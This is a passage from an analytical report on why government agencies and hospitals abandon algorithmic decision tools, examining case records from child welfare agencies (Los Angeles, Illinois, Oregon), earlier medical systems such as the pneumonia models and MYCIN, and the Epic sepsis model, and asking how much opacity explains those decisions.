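"Effectiveness" covers tools that failed a test and tools whose value nobody could demonstrate. The first group includes a Swedish system that issued warnings and withheld unemployment benefits, which the government switched off after a 2018 review found that 10–15% of its decisions were wrong. PredPol, an American program that forecasts where crimes will occur, belongs to the second group. When Kent Police in England dropped it in 2018, the force said that the forecasts had a good record but that it was harder to show they had helped reduce crime. Kent could audit the program's accuracy but not its usefulness, because that would have required knowing how much crime there would have been without it. The force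 also wanted to avoid a continuing license fee, so the attribution grade for this case is "one of several stated reasons".

Redden and colleagues discuss vendors' secrecy mainly as a procurement problem. One of their examples is a Massachusetts commission that rejected risk assessment tools for bail decisions in 2019, partly because most are proprietary, which would make the results hard for defendants to challenge and for courts to understand. But this was the last of the commission's six reasons. Another was that few defendants in the state missed their court dates, so a tool would add little. The procurement category also includes bad contract terms and products that don't fit local needs. Even if secrecy had caused all six cancellations in the category, they would make up only a tenth of the list.

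Legal action can hide the problem more thoroughly. In 2010 the Houston school district began scoring its teachers with software from the company SAS, and it planned to dismiss those whom the software rated ineffective. SAS treated the algorithm as a trade secret, so teachers could not see the evidence against them. Teachers and their union sued, and the court ruled for them on procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure. The district ended the contract in 2016. Secrecy was central to the dispute, but the teachers, not the district, complained that they could not check the scores. The district had used the scores for six years, and Redden and colleagues do not record it saying why it stopped, so the grade is "inferred by outsiders".

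The survey offers the strongest support for the idea that organizations abandon what they cannot check. Three of the difficulties respondents could choose from come close to an inability to check: no correct answers to test against, no suitable definition of success, and no way to run a proper evaluation. At least one of these contributed to the abandonment of 9 of the 12 cancelled systems. One team gave up a program for identifying high-risk labor operations before building it, partly because the team had no reliable list of offenders. The respondent thought that news reports or a list of vessels involved in illegal fishing could substitute for one, and that the team might try again in partnership with front-line organizations.

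Twelve cases from volunteers cannot establish a rate, even though nine out of 12 is a high proportion. Most respondents also chose other reasons. Almost all the projects were unfinished, so nobody knows whether the finished tools would have been useful, and a team that cannot evaluate its own prototype has a sound reason to stop.

In one case from the incident database, Chappidi and Singh explicitly link a system's abandonment to the inability to evaluate it. The Italian state used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts as part of a school reform called La Buona Scuola ("the good school"). Chappidi and Singh write that its builders lacked the necessary expertise and that the result was impossible to evaluate, which ultimately led to its abandonment. They quote, in translation, an Italian audit report that called the system "bombastic, redundant and non-maintenance-oriented". The auditors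 evidently saw enough of the software to criticize its design, so poor construction seems to have been a bigger obstacle than secrecy. The account is second-hand, and its grade is again "inferred by outsiders". It is also a weak example of an institution losing a useful tool, because software this poorly built probably did not assign teachers well.

### Signs that it is rarer than supposed

Only about six of the 61 entries that Redden and colleagues compiled mention ignorance of how a system worked, either as a reason for cancelling it or as a criticism. These are the Houston and Massachusetts cases, a child welfare pilot in Los Angeles County, a benefits tool in the English district of North Tyneside, a Polish system for sorting unemployed people, and a Danish tax-collection system that the supplier understood better than the authority did. At one point Redden and colleagues attribute the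 Los Angeles decision to this ignorance alone, but their entry also cites a false positive rate of 95%. They don't report it as the deciding body's only reason in any of the other five cases. The true number may be higher, because some bodies explained very little. Police in Ottawa ended a facial recognition pilot without giving details, and police in Durham, England, said only that their risk tool was no longer supported.

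The North Tyneside tool allows a rare comparison, because at least three other UK councils dropped the same type of product. It rates housing benefit applications by risk so that staff can concentrate their checks on the riskiest. North Tyneside stopped using its version in 2019 because the software often rated low-risk claims as high-risk without giving a reason, which delayed payments. Bristol's supplier also kept the basis of the ratings confidential, but the council used the tool for about six years. It decided not to renew the contract in 2020 because the tool had not saved staff the expected work or made processing much faster. Of the other two councils, one dropped the tool after finding that it made no material difference, and the other did so because it needed to save money.

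Bristol's decision is graded "contradicted". The council used the tool even though it could not see why any claim received its rating. It measured workload and processing times, found that the tool was of little use, and acted on those measurements.

Opacity can even keep a tool in use longer. Johnson and colleagues found that independent audits were highly effective at getting algorithms abandoned, but that critics struggled to carry them out without access to the algorithm. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Nobody in the state could explain to one beneficiary why the hours had fallen. Officials still resisted calls to drop the algorithm, and the state gave it up three years later, after a court had invalidated it. Jordan's government refuses to disclose the poverty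 indicators used by an algorithm that allocates cash assistance, which was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote.

In the decision model's terms, these officials seem to have faced little extra blame for following an output they could not explain. The people harmed by errors were outside the institution and had few ways to impose consequences. In such cases, making a tool easier to check may lead to more cancellations, because outsiders can then prove that it works badly. Cancellations could rise even while institutions keep more of their good tools.

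### What the lists leave out

Even a complete list of cancelled tools would not show whether opacity causes cancellation. If 80% of the tools agencies buy are proprietary, about 80% of the cancelled ones will be too, even if secrecy plays no part in any decision. A proper test would compare how often agencies drop tools they can check with how often they drop similar tools they cannot. None of the three teams had a sample that allowed this comparison. The 16 surviving algorithms in the study by Johnson and colleagues do not allow it either, because all of them had attracted campaigns.

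Public lists also overrepresent scandals. Of the 31 systems that agencies cancelled after putting them into use, 17 had received investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. Decisions made without publicity are discovered mostly by accident. Redden and colleagues learned of two of the four UK councils only because people there had given anonymous interviews for a separate project. The lists usually omit nominal use, like that of the breast radiologists.

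This bias could hide many cases in which an organization found it could not check a tool and dropped it before anyone complained. It could equally hide many cancellations over cost or inconvenience, so it gives no reason to think that inability to check explains a larger share of decisions than the public cases suggest. The three collections also do not independently confirm one another. Johnson and colleagues searched the same repository as Chappidi and Singh, and several of their cases, including PredPol, are also among the 61.

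Stated reasons can also be incomplete. Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics faulted for spreading misinformation, and publicly cited the cost of maintaining it. Chappidi and Singh treat both as factors, but anyone relying on Stanford's statement would have recorded only the cost.

Many suspended systems later return. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases because the owner had reinstated the system, modified it, or stopped using it in only one place. Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one customer gave it up, so PredPol qualifies although dozens of American cities had contracts for it. After the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and SoundThinking still maintains versions of the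 forecasting software.

Some organizations drop a system but keep automating the task. Three of the 12 abandoned projects in the survey ended partly because it was easier to outsource the work or buy an existing tool. A buyer may know even less about how the replacement works than it knew about its own prototype.

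## Case records from child welfare agencies

A memo from Los Angeles County makes it possible to compare a tool that an agency dropped with one that it kept. People in the county called both tools black boxes.

A child welfare agency in the United States receives reports of abuse or neglect and decides which to investigate. After an investigation, it may close the matter, open a case and offer the family services, or remove the child from home. *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making® and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety* (Nash, 2017) reviews the tools that help with these decisions. Nash was a retired judge who directed a county's Office of Child Protection. The county's Board of Supervisors asked for the review after the death of an 11-year-old boy whose family the child welfare department had investigated four times.

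### Project AURA

SAS, the company whose software scored Houston's teachers, developed Project AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment) with the county's Department of Children and Family Services. The tool scored children in contact with the department on the likelihood of a "tragic outcome". By the end of the pilot in October 2014, it had correctly identified 171 children as at the highest risk and wrongly identified 3,829.

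Its precision was therefore 171 out of 4,000, or about 4.3%. The other 95.7% of its flags were wrong, which is evidently where the often-quoted "95% false positive rate" comes from. But a false positive rate is the share of unharmed children whom the tool flagged. Calculating it requires the total number of children scored, which Nash does not give. If SAS scored 100,000 children and 200 came to serious harm, the false positive rate would be 3,829 out of 99,800, or about 3.8%.

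The precision figure also doesn't show how well the tool predicted harm. In the invented example, 4,000 children picked at random would include about 8 of the 200 who came to harm, so finding 171 would be impressive. If 2,000 children had come to harm, a random pick would include about 80, so AURA would have done only about twice as well as chance and missed more than 1,800 children. Nash's figures fit either case, so they don't establish that Los Angeles gave up a useful tool. They do show that the tool raised 22 wrong flags for every correct one, and Nash's first objection was that so many could overwhelm a department that had to respond to them.

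Nash's second objection was that the SAS model was proprietary and closed, so nobody could tell how the variables influenced the scores. An auditor could still audit the tool as a whole, because counting its errors required only the scores and the children's later histories. Opening the model would not have changed the error count, but it might have made the flags easier to sort if the reasons for a score had pointed caseworkers to facts they could verify in a child's file. With 4,000 flags to get through, each check would have had to be quick.

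The grade is "one of several stated reasons", and the evidence for even that is weak. Nash wrote two and a half years after the pilot, from a different county office, and lists the two problems without saying that either caused the department's decision.

### Structured Decision Making in Los Angeles

Structured Decision Making is a set of assessments that caseworkers complete about a family. The safety assessment covers immediate danger. The risk assessment estimates how likely the family is to return to the agency's attention in the next 12 to 18 months, based on facts such as earlier investigations, substance use, housing and criminal history. All 58 California counties used the system in 2017.

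Complaints about the tool closely resembled the second objection to AURA. The model was proprietary, and neither users nor evaluators could see how it weighted the answers. According to Nash, this contributed to staff's belief that the weights were unfair to poor families. Several caseworkers reported that colleagues filled in the tool more often to document a decision they had already made than to reach one. Some used it only because they "have to".

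Completion records would not reveal this nominal use, because staff completed the risk assessment for almost all allegations that investigators had substantiated (found evidence to support) or judged inconclusive. The county's data on children who later died or suffered a near-fatal or other critical incident are more informative. Among these children, a high or very high risk score almost never led to an open case on its own. The department opened a case for only 5 of the 167 children with such scores whose allegations investigators had not substantiated, compared with 304 of the 471 whose allegations they had.

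A department rule explains this more directly than distrust of a black box, though distrust may account for some of it. In a 2010 notice, the department told staff never to open a case for a child without a substantiated allegation. The tool's manual recommended opening a case for every family with a high or very high score, so even a caseworker who trusted the score completely would have broken the rule by following the manual.

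The grade for this nominal use is "inferred by outsiders" because Nash, not the caseworkers, links the neglect of the scores to the hidden weights. The caseworkers themselves complained that the tool left out much of a family's story, focused too narrowly on the caregiver, and came with too little training.

Nash nevertheless recommended that the county keep Structured Decision Making. Both tools were closed, so secrecy cannot explain the different outcomes. One difference is that the older tool had validation studies, including a 2014 statewide study in which its developer followed California families for 18 months after their assessment.

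| Risk class | New investigation | Substantiated maltreatment | Child removed from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.9% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 31.3% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| High | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.8% |
| Very high | 49.4% | 22.9% | 13.4% |

Every outcome was more common in higher risk classes. Independent researchers had also judged the tool valid where agencies provided good training and supervision. Nobody had validated it on Los Angeles families alone, and Nash thought this made the distrust worse.

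The table also shows that 77% of the families in the top class had no substantiated maltreatment in the following 18 months. Their classifications were wrong by the measure on which AURA did so badly, though the comparison is not quite fair to either tool because substantiated maltreatment is far more common than the tragedies AURA was meant to predict. But Nash does not treat those families as false positives. A "very high" classification was one consideration among several, whereas a department that received a list of 4,000 endangered children would have to act on each case.

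The tool's established position probably mattered as well. The state monitored whether caseworkers were completing it, other counties relied on it, and Nash saw no strong alternative. AURA was a pilot that the department could stop pursuing. For the established tool, Nash instead proposed ways to verify it: a validation study in Los Angeles or a comparable county, enough disclosure about the algorithms for others to test them, and retraining that would show staff the evidence of validity. The same complaint about a closed model that accompanied AURA's abandonment led here to a request for disclosure.

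### Illinois and the meaning of a score

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services began using Rapid Safety Feedback in 2015, when a new director was trying to reduce child deaths. The nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, supplied the tool. Each night the two organizations received data from the state's case-tracking system, and by morning every child who was the subject of an abuse allegation had a score from 1 to 100. The department dropped the program in December 2017. The Associated Press (2017) put its cost at $366,000.

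The next director, Beverly Walker, explained that the software "didn't seem to be predicting much". Two children under two had died after multiple abuse allegations, and the software had flagged neither of them. It had also produced a large number of alarms about other children. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not 'Predicting Much'* relays a *Chicago Tribune* finding that the software gave 4,100 children a 90 percent probability of death or serious injury, and gave 369 a probability of 100 percent.

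If 90% had been a real probability, about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered a serious injury within two years. Eckerd Connects replied that the scores measured how closely a child's record resembled those of children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment, not the probability of harm, and that the wording on the department's portal was confusing. Caseworkers had therefore been reading a measure of similarity as a forecast. The forecasting experiments found that people who expect near perfection from a model lose confidence when they see it err. A label such as "100% chance of death" can lead people to expect that level of accuracy.

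Eckerd defended the model and blamed the data, saying that the department had acknowledged multiple errors in the records it supplied and that accurate records would have produced different results. The *Tribune* did find data entry errors in the files of the two dead children, and the system did not link investigations of a child to those of siblings or of other adults in the home. Eckerd also pointed out that 4,100 cases were under 3% of the more than 150,000 it had analyzed, which answers the complaint about volume better than the complaint about accuracy. Neither side said in this exchange how many flagged children later came to harm, so the tool's precision remained unknown and nobody had shown that it was useful.

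The algorithm was proprietary, and Gizmodo noted that caseworkers could not learn exactly which facts affected a score or how much. This secrecy may have done some damage, since a caseworker might have noticed that a sibling's record was missing if the portal had listed the facts behind each score. But Walker did not give secrecy as a reason for dropping the tool. According to Redden and colleagues, state investigators found in April 2017 that the department had wrongly processed the tool's no-bid contract as a grant. The controversy contributed to the previous director's resignation, and the tool had few defenders when Walker took over.

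"Contradicted" is the closest grade, because the department compared the alerts with what happened to children and its director acted on the comparison. The check was crude, however, because two missed deaths among more than 150,000 cases are weak evidence of a tool's overall accuracy. A proper audit might have found the tool accurate or inaccurate.

The product's history in other states gives further reason to doubt that secrecy was decisive. In *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 survey for the American Civil Liberties Union, Samant, Horowitz and colleagues found that Alaska, Louisiana, Ohio and Oklahoma had also dropped Rapid Safety Feedback. Alaska cited difficulty implementing the tool and questionable results. Ohio decided it was better to review a wider range of cases than the algorithm selected. Florida, Indiana, Maine and New Hampshire were still using the tool. All of these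 states bought it from the same vendor, so something other than the vendor's secrecy must explain why some kept it and others dropped it.

### Oregon's two tools

Oregon built its own Safety at Screening Tool, which gave hotline workers a risk score for each child named in a report. Workers began using it in 2018. In November 2019 the state's Department of Human Services published an account of how the tool worked, including a list of its more than 180 variables, the procedure for testing the model, and the model's error rates for different racial groups.

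The tool gave each child two scores from 1 to 4. One reflected the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years if staff investigated the report. The other reflected the chance of a future investigation if they did not investigate. To test the scores, the department calculated the scores the tool would have given 144,166 children in past reports. It used only information available at the time and models it had trained on other children and other reports. The results for removal were as follows.

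| Score | Share of children | Investigated after the report | Removed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 67% | 55% |
| 3 | 21% | 55% | 16% |
| 2 | 61% | 47% | 3% |
| 1 | 15% | 34% | 1% |

These figures allow the calculation that was impossible for AURA. If scores of 3 and 4 count as flags, about 79% of the flags were wrong, meaning the agency did not remove the child. Yet the false positive rate was only about 20%, since the tool gave low scores to most children who stayed at home.

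The department had also tried to correct for racial bias by setting different score thresholds for different racial groups. Before the correction, the false positive rate for removal ranged from 15% in one group to 34% in another. Afterwards it ranged from 20% to 27%, and the model's overall accuracy fell only from 81% to 79%. This audit of the tool was unusually thorough for a child welfare agency, though an agency's audit of its own work is less convincing than an outsider's.

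In May 2022 the department told staff by email that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022) report in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that the department wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated, and that the decision followed "extensive analysis". A spokesman, Jake Sunderland, declined to describe the disparities. Weeks earlier the Associated Press had published research on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the Pennsylvania tool that inspired Oregon's. The researchers had found that it flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation in its first years.

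Sunderland denied that Oregon was reacting to bad publicity, though the timing suggests it was, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had contacted the department about racial bias after the story appeared. In Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use*, Sunderland said that the department had decided in 2021 to replace its screening process with Structured Decision Making, and that the old score could not be incorporated into the new tool. Oregon DHS's manual for the replacement, *SDM® Screening and Response Priority Assessment Policy and Procedures* (2021), supports at least part of this account, because it is dated November 2021, five months before the story. The publicity may still have affected how the department announced the change, or how much it emphasized race.

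The technical explanation is less clear. Sunderland contrasted the "family specific information" in the new tool with the "aggregate" data behind the old score, but the old tool's published variables included the child's own earlier reports, investigations and foster care placements. Like any statistical tool, it used weights learned from many families and applied them to the facts of one.

Oregon moved from a tool with published variables and error rates to a screening assessment from Structured Decision Making (SDM), a product line that Los Angeles staff called a black box. The Los Angeles complaint concerned the weights in a different SDM instrument, the risk assessment. The screening assessment helps a hotline worker decide whether a report needs a response in person and how soon. Oregon has published the rules for it, most recently in Oregon DHS's *SDM® Screening and Response Time Assessment*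 (2024). Samant and colleagues describe SDM as based mainly on clinical judgment and policy.

The two tools were therefore open to different kinds of checks. Outsiders could examine the old tool's variables and its record on past cases, but a hotline worker could not reproduce a score that a machine-learning model had calculated from 180 variables. Families could not see their scores, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. A tool based on written rules should be easier to check in a single case, because a worker can compare the rule with the facts in the report. News reports of the switch give no error rates for the new tool, so they don't show whether it would make better decisions. Oregon may have made individual decisions easier to check but given up a tool that it had already audited as a whole.

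The department never gave that as its reason for the switch, though it would be a reasonable one. The grade is "contradicted" because Oregon had built the tool, could inspect every part of it and had measured its errors. Wyden overlooked the 2019 results when he called such algorithms "untested".

Other agencies have given up tools they could inspect. In 2019 Wisconsin stopped using a five-variable model that predicted which children would return to foster care, because the federal funding had ended. California had supported work on a transparent "glass box" model after AURA, but the state stopped exploring predictive tools in 2019 over concerns about racial equity. Both cases are graded "contradicted".

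### Hackney, New Zealand and Gladsaxe

The London borough of Hackney tried the Early Help Profiling System, from the company Xantura, between 2015 and 2019. The system combined school attendance, health, housing and other records, and each month gave social workers a list of 10 to 20 families who might need support. Xantura would not disclose how it worked, citing commercial sensitivity, and argued that telling families about the use of their data would make the system less effective. But the council's stated reason for stopping, as Redden and colleagues report, was that it had not seen the expected benefits and that the limited, uneven data did not yield insights useful enough to justify more spending. The grade is "contradicted", because Hackney could judge the results of the pilot without seeing the model. An earlier report had credited the alerts with leading to support for 400 families,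 but that figure includes any families social workers would have found anyway.

In New Zealand, researchers at the University of Auckland developed a model for the government to identify children under two who were at high risk of abuse or neglect, so that services could offer their families help at home. The government made the model public and commissioned an ethical review, which concluded that many of the ethical concerns could be mitigated. Other academics examined the published model and objected that its most heavily weighted variables were proxies for poverty, and that it would place many families under unjustified suspicion. In 2015 Anne Tolley, the minister for social development, stopped the project before a planned observational study. The grade for this case is "contradicted", because openness gave critics much of their material. Stopping the project also prevented a study that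 might have provided better evidence of whether the predictions were accurate. Nobody had shown that the model would lead to better protection for children.

Gladsaxe, a municipality in Denmark, designed a model to find vulnerable children before they showed signs of needing help. It used 44 risk indicators, including parents' unemployment, mental illness, divorce and missed medical appointments. In 2017 Gladsaxe and two other municipalities asked for a legal exemption to use it. The national government refused because it hoped to change the law for all 98 Danish municipalities. Politicians, academics and the press criticized the plan as mass monitoring of families. In December 2018 somebody stole a computer from Gladsaxe's city hall that held confidential data on about 20,000 citizens, and the government shelved its proposed change to the law that month. Gladsaxe never used the model, so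 this is a case of non-adoption. The closest grade is "contradicted", because the stated concern was whether municipalities could protect personal data, and Gladsaxe had built the model itself. The model's usefulness was unknown. A Gladsaxe official later argued for a small trial with external review, which would have produced some evidence.

### Whether acting on the scores would have helped

Researchers or agencies had published evidence on how well scores from Structured Decision Making, Oregon's tool and the New Zealand model tracked later events. Samant and colleagues explain a weakness in such evidence. Removal from home is an agency decision and does not necessarily mean that anyone mistreated the child, so a model can predict removals accurately by learning which families the agency tends to treat severely. New investigations have the same problem as an outcome, and substantiated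 allegations have it to a lesser extent. An audit against these outcomes may describe the agency's behavior precisely while giving much less information about harm to children.

A tool that predicts real harm is useful only if it also improves decisions. Oregon's back-test suggests where improvement was possible. Staff had investigated 34% of the children who would have received the lowest removal score, although the agency later removed only 1% of that group. They had screened out a third of the children who would have received the highest score, and the agency later removed 40% of those it had screened out. Screeners who saw the scores might have moved some investigations from the first group to the second. But staff made these decisions without the scores, so the back-test cannot show what they would have done differently with them.

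Department records from Los Angeles provide slightly more direct evidence. Families with high or very high scores came back to the agency's attention more often when it had not opened a case than when it had opened one and provided services. Nash took this as support for acting on the scores. The difference could also have arisen because caseworkers chose whom to help, and families who accept help may have been less likely to return anyway.

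The boy whose death prompted the review came from a family that the risk assessment had rated high-risk in all four investigations, and Nash concluded that the tool "got it right" in this case. That judgment is easy in hindsight, since most high-risk families never suffer such a tragedy. Following the scores also would not have directed attention to every child in danger. Of the 254 children in the county's analysis who had a risk score and later died, 112 (44%) had a low or moderate score.

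## Case records from hospitals

In the 1990s, a group of American medical researchers decided against using a neural network on pneumonia patients solely because they could not check it, although it was their most accurate model. None of the child welfare agencies gave that as its only reason for dropping a tool.

### The pneumonia models

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. They trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on 4,352 others. The records came from 78 hospitals, and about 11% of the patients had died.

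*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a method from the original study, on which the lead author had worked. The method produced rules that anyone could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The rule looked absurd because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. But the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

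The models were trained on what happens to patients in hospital, but doctors would have used them to decide who could stay at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that, because they had data only on inpatients, they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption does not hold for asthmatic patients. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of them die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that puts their risk at 5% matches the hospital records perfectly, but using it to send them home would quadruple their deaths.

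Error rates on held-out records could not have revealed this flaw, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so someone had to look inside a model to find it. The neural network had almost certainly learned the pattern too, but what it had learned was spread over about 600 weights, and Cooper and colleagues noted that it was hard to see what such a network had learned or to modify it.

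The team knew of several ways to fix the network's asthma problem, such as retraining it without the asthma variable. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team held the network back because its members could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The team went forward only with readable models such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

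How much accuracy they gave up depends on the dataset. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. On the dataset Cooper and colleagues used, the network's lead was about 0.02.

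Cooper and colleagues preferred a measure closer to the clinical decision, the death rate among the patients each model rated safest. When each model selected about 30% of patients as likely survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died. The death rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. That margin could matter when the rates are so low, but the test was too small to establish that any model differed from logistic regression. Establishing a difference would have required about 450,000 patients on average. Refusing the network therefore meant a substantial loss of accuracy on one dataset and possibly almost no loss on the other.

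Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a more flexible kind of readable model. It calculates the probability of death, *p*, from a sum:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + one term for each feature + one term for each of a few pairs of features.

Each term in the model is a graph that a doctor can look at. The temperature graph, for instance, shows how many points a given fever adds to the total. One extra point raises a 10% risk of death to about 23%, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point. The model had 56 graphs, one for each of its 46 features and 10 pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. A lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would have put the old neural network at about 0.86, so the readable model nearly matched it.

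One graph showed asthma lowering the risk of death. The researchers could delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, but they would have to rely on medical judgment to redraw it because the data contained no asthmatic patients treated at home. Other graphs showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The original team had not recognized these two patterns despite having several readable models, which suggests that having a readable model is not enough. The discovery also supports the team's decision to withhold the network, since the data did contain more misleading patterns than the team had found.

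Reading every graph becomes impractical in a larger model. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. The readable model matched the best model they tested, with an AUC of 0.783, but had more than 4,000 terms. They suggest showing doctors the terms that contribute most to a patient's score. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. A doctor can confirm those stays in the patient's file, but that does not show that the prediction is right. A flaw like the asthma rule could also go unnoticed among thousands of unexamined terms.

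The grade for the neural network is "sole stated reason", with two reservations. A participant wrote the explicit account of the decision about 20 years later. Also, the decision was made by a research team choosing models for a clinical trial, not by a hospital giving up a working system.

The network's usefulness is also uncertain. It ranked most patients well, but when it rated an asthmatic patient safe and a doctor wanted to admit them, the doctor would usually have been right. A trial comparing doctors with and without the network could have settled the question, at some risk to the patients in it. The team's refusal was reasonable given what the team knew, and the accuracy figures alone could not have shown that refusing was a mistake.

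### MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Doctors answered questions about the patient, and the program applied rules based on the judgment of specialists. Doctors could also type commands such as WHY and HOW to get explanations of its conclusions, yet no hospital ever used the program routinely.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a test of the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN, five faculty specialists, two less senior doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside experts then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers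 was a computer.

The experts judged MYCIN's treatment acceptable in 65% of their ratings. The faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them reached 62.5%. The treatment the patients had received scored 57.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN's treatment also covered the organism responsible in every case where that organism was treatable. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to prove that it was better, but they are decent evidence that it performed at a specialist's level. The experts often disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

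*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why MYCIN went no further. Its developers expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance". A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of typed questions, many about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. Meanwhile, the project had lost two medical experts and was short of funding, and the developers increasingly wanted to start again with a better design. By late 1978 they had stopped active work on the program, and new antibiotics soon made its knowledge out of date.

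In the decision model described earlier, the official already has the tool's output. But a doctor using MYCIN would have had to spend up to an hour getting the output before checking it, and better explanations would not have reduced that time.

Doctors nevertheless told researchers that they wanted explanations most. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians, 85 of whom had registered for a course on medical computing, and had them rate 15 possible requirements for a computer adviser on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice scored highest, at 1.42, followed by being available at any time and place, at 1.14. Demanding little effort to learn or use scored 0.35, not requiring typing scored 0.26, and never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45.

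The physicians surveyed ranked explanation far above ease of use, which seems to conflict with the developers' account. But neither source is based on observing doctors accept or refuse MYCIN on a ward. It is easy to ask for explanations on a questionnaire, but harder to find time to read them when patients are waiting. The respondents also came from one area, and many were interested enough in computers to take a course. Most plausibly, many doctors would not accept a program without explanations, but explanations could not make up for having to spend an hour at a terminal.

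The survey offers little evidence that fear of lawsuits kept such programs out of hospitals. On average, the physicians thought computer advisers were somewhat unlikely to cause serious legal and ethical problems. They worried more that the programs would increase government control of medicine. The developers' list of barriers also omits liability, though a program that never reached the ward could not have led to a lawsuit.

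ONCOCIN, a successor to MYCIN, offers some evidence that workflow matters. It advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients in experimental treatment programs, and Stanford's clinic began using it on a limited basis in May 1981. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering data on a screen laid out like the paper form it replaced. The developers had chosen the field partly because it suited this workflow. ONCOCIN's recommendations also drew on written treatment protocols, which doctors could check them against. A comparison with MYCIN therefore cannot separate the effect of convenience from the effect of being able to check each recommendation more easily.

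MYCIN is graded "contradicted" because its developers could inspect every rule, had tested its advice against that of specialists, and shelved it for other reasons. They believed that doctors had rejected earlier, purely statistical programs largely because those programs gave no explanations. Those programs are graded "inferred by outsiders", and the developers admitted that they could not prove the point without a controlled study in a clinic.

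### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have also adopted tools without checking them and kept using them after outsiders found that they performed poorly. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to a large share of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high score can trigger an alert. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when a University of Michigan team published a large independent test of it.

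*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients and reports an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. It therefore caught 843 cases while flagging roughly 6,900 hospitalizations, a precision of about 12%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

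Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement concerned what counts as sepsis and when it begins. A member of the Michigan team, quoted in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The Michigan team had used clinical criteria from two federal agencies, so the two sides counted the model's errors against different definitions of sepsis.

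A sepsis model can also do well by detecting what doctors already suspect, if it uses the tests and treatments for sepsis in the patient's record. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions it made after patients had received these tests or treatments. An alert at that point gives the doctor little new information. An audit that doesn't account for this timing could pass a tool that adds nothing to the staff's own judgment.

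Researchers could do these studies even though the model was secret, but the results could not show how well it would work in other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital that relied on another's results could easily have overestimated or underestimated how well the model would work for its own patients.

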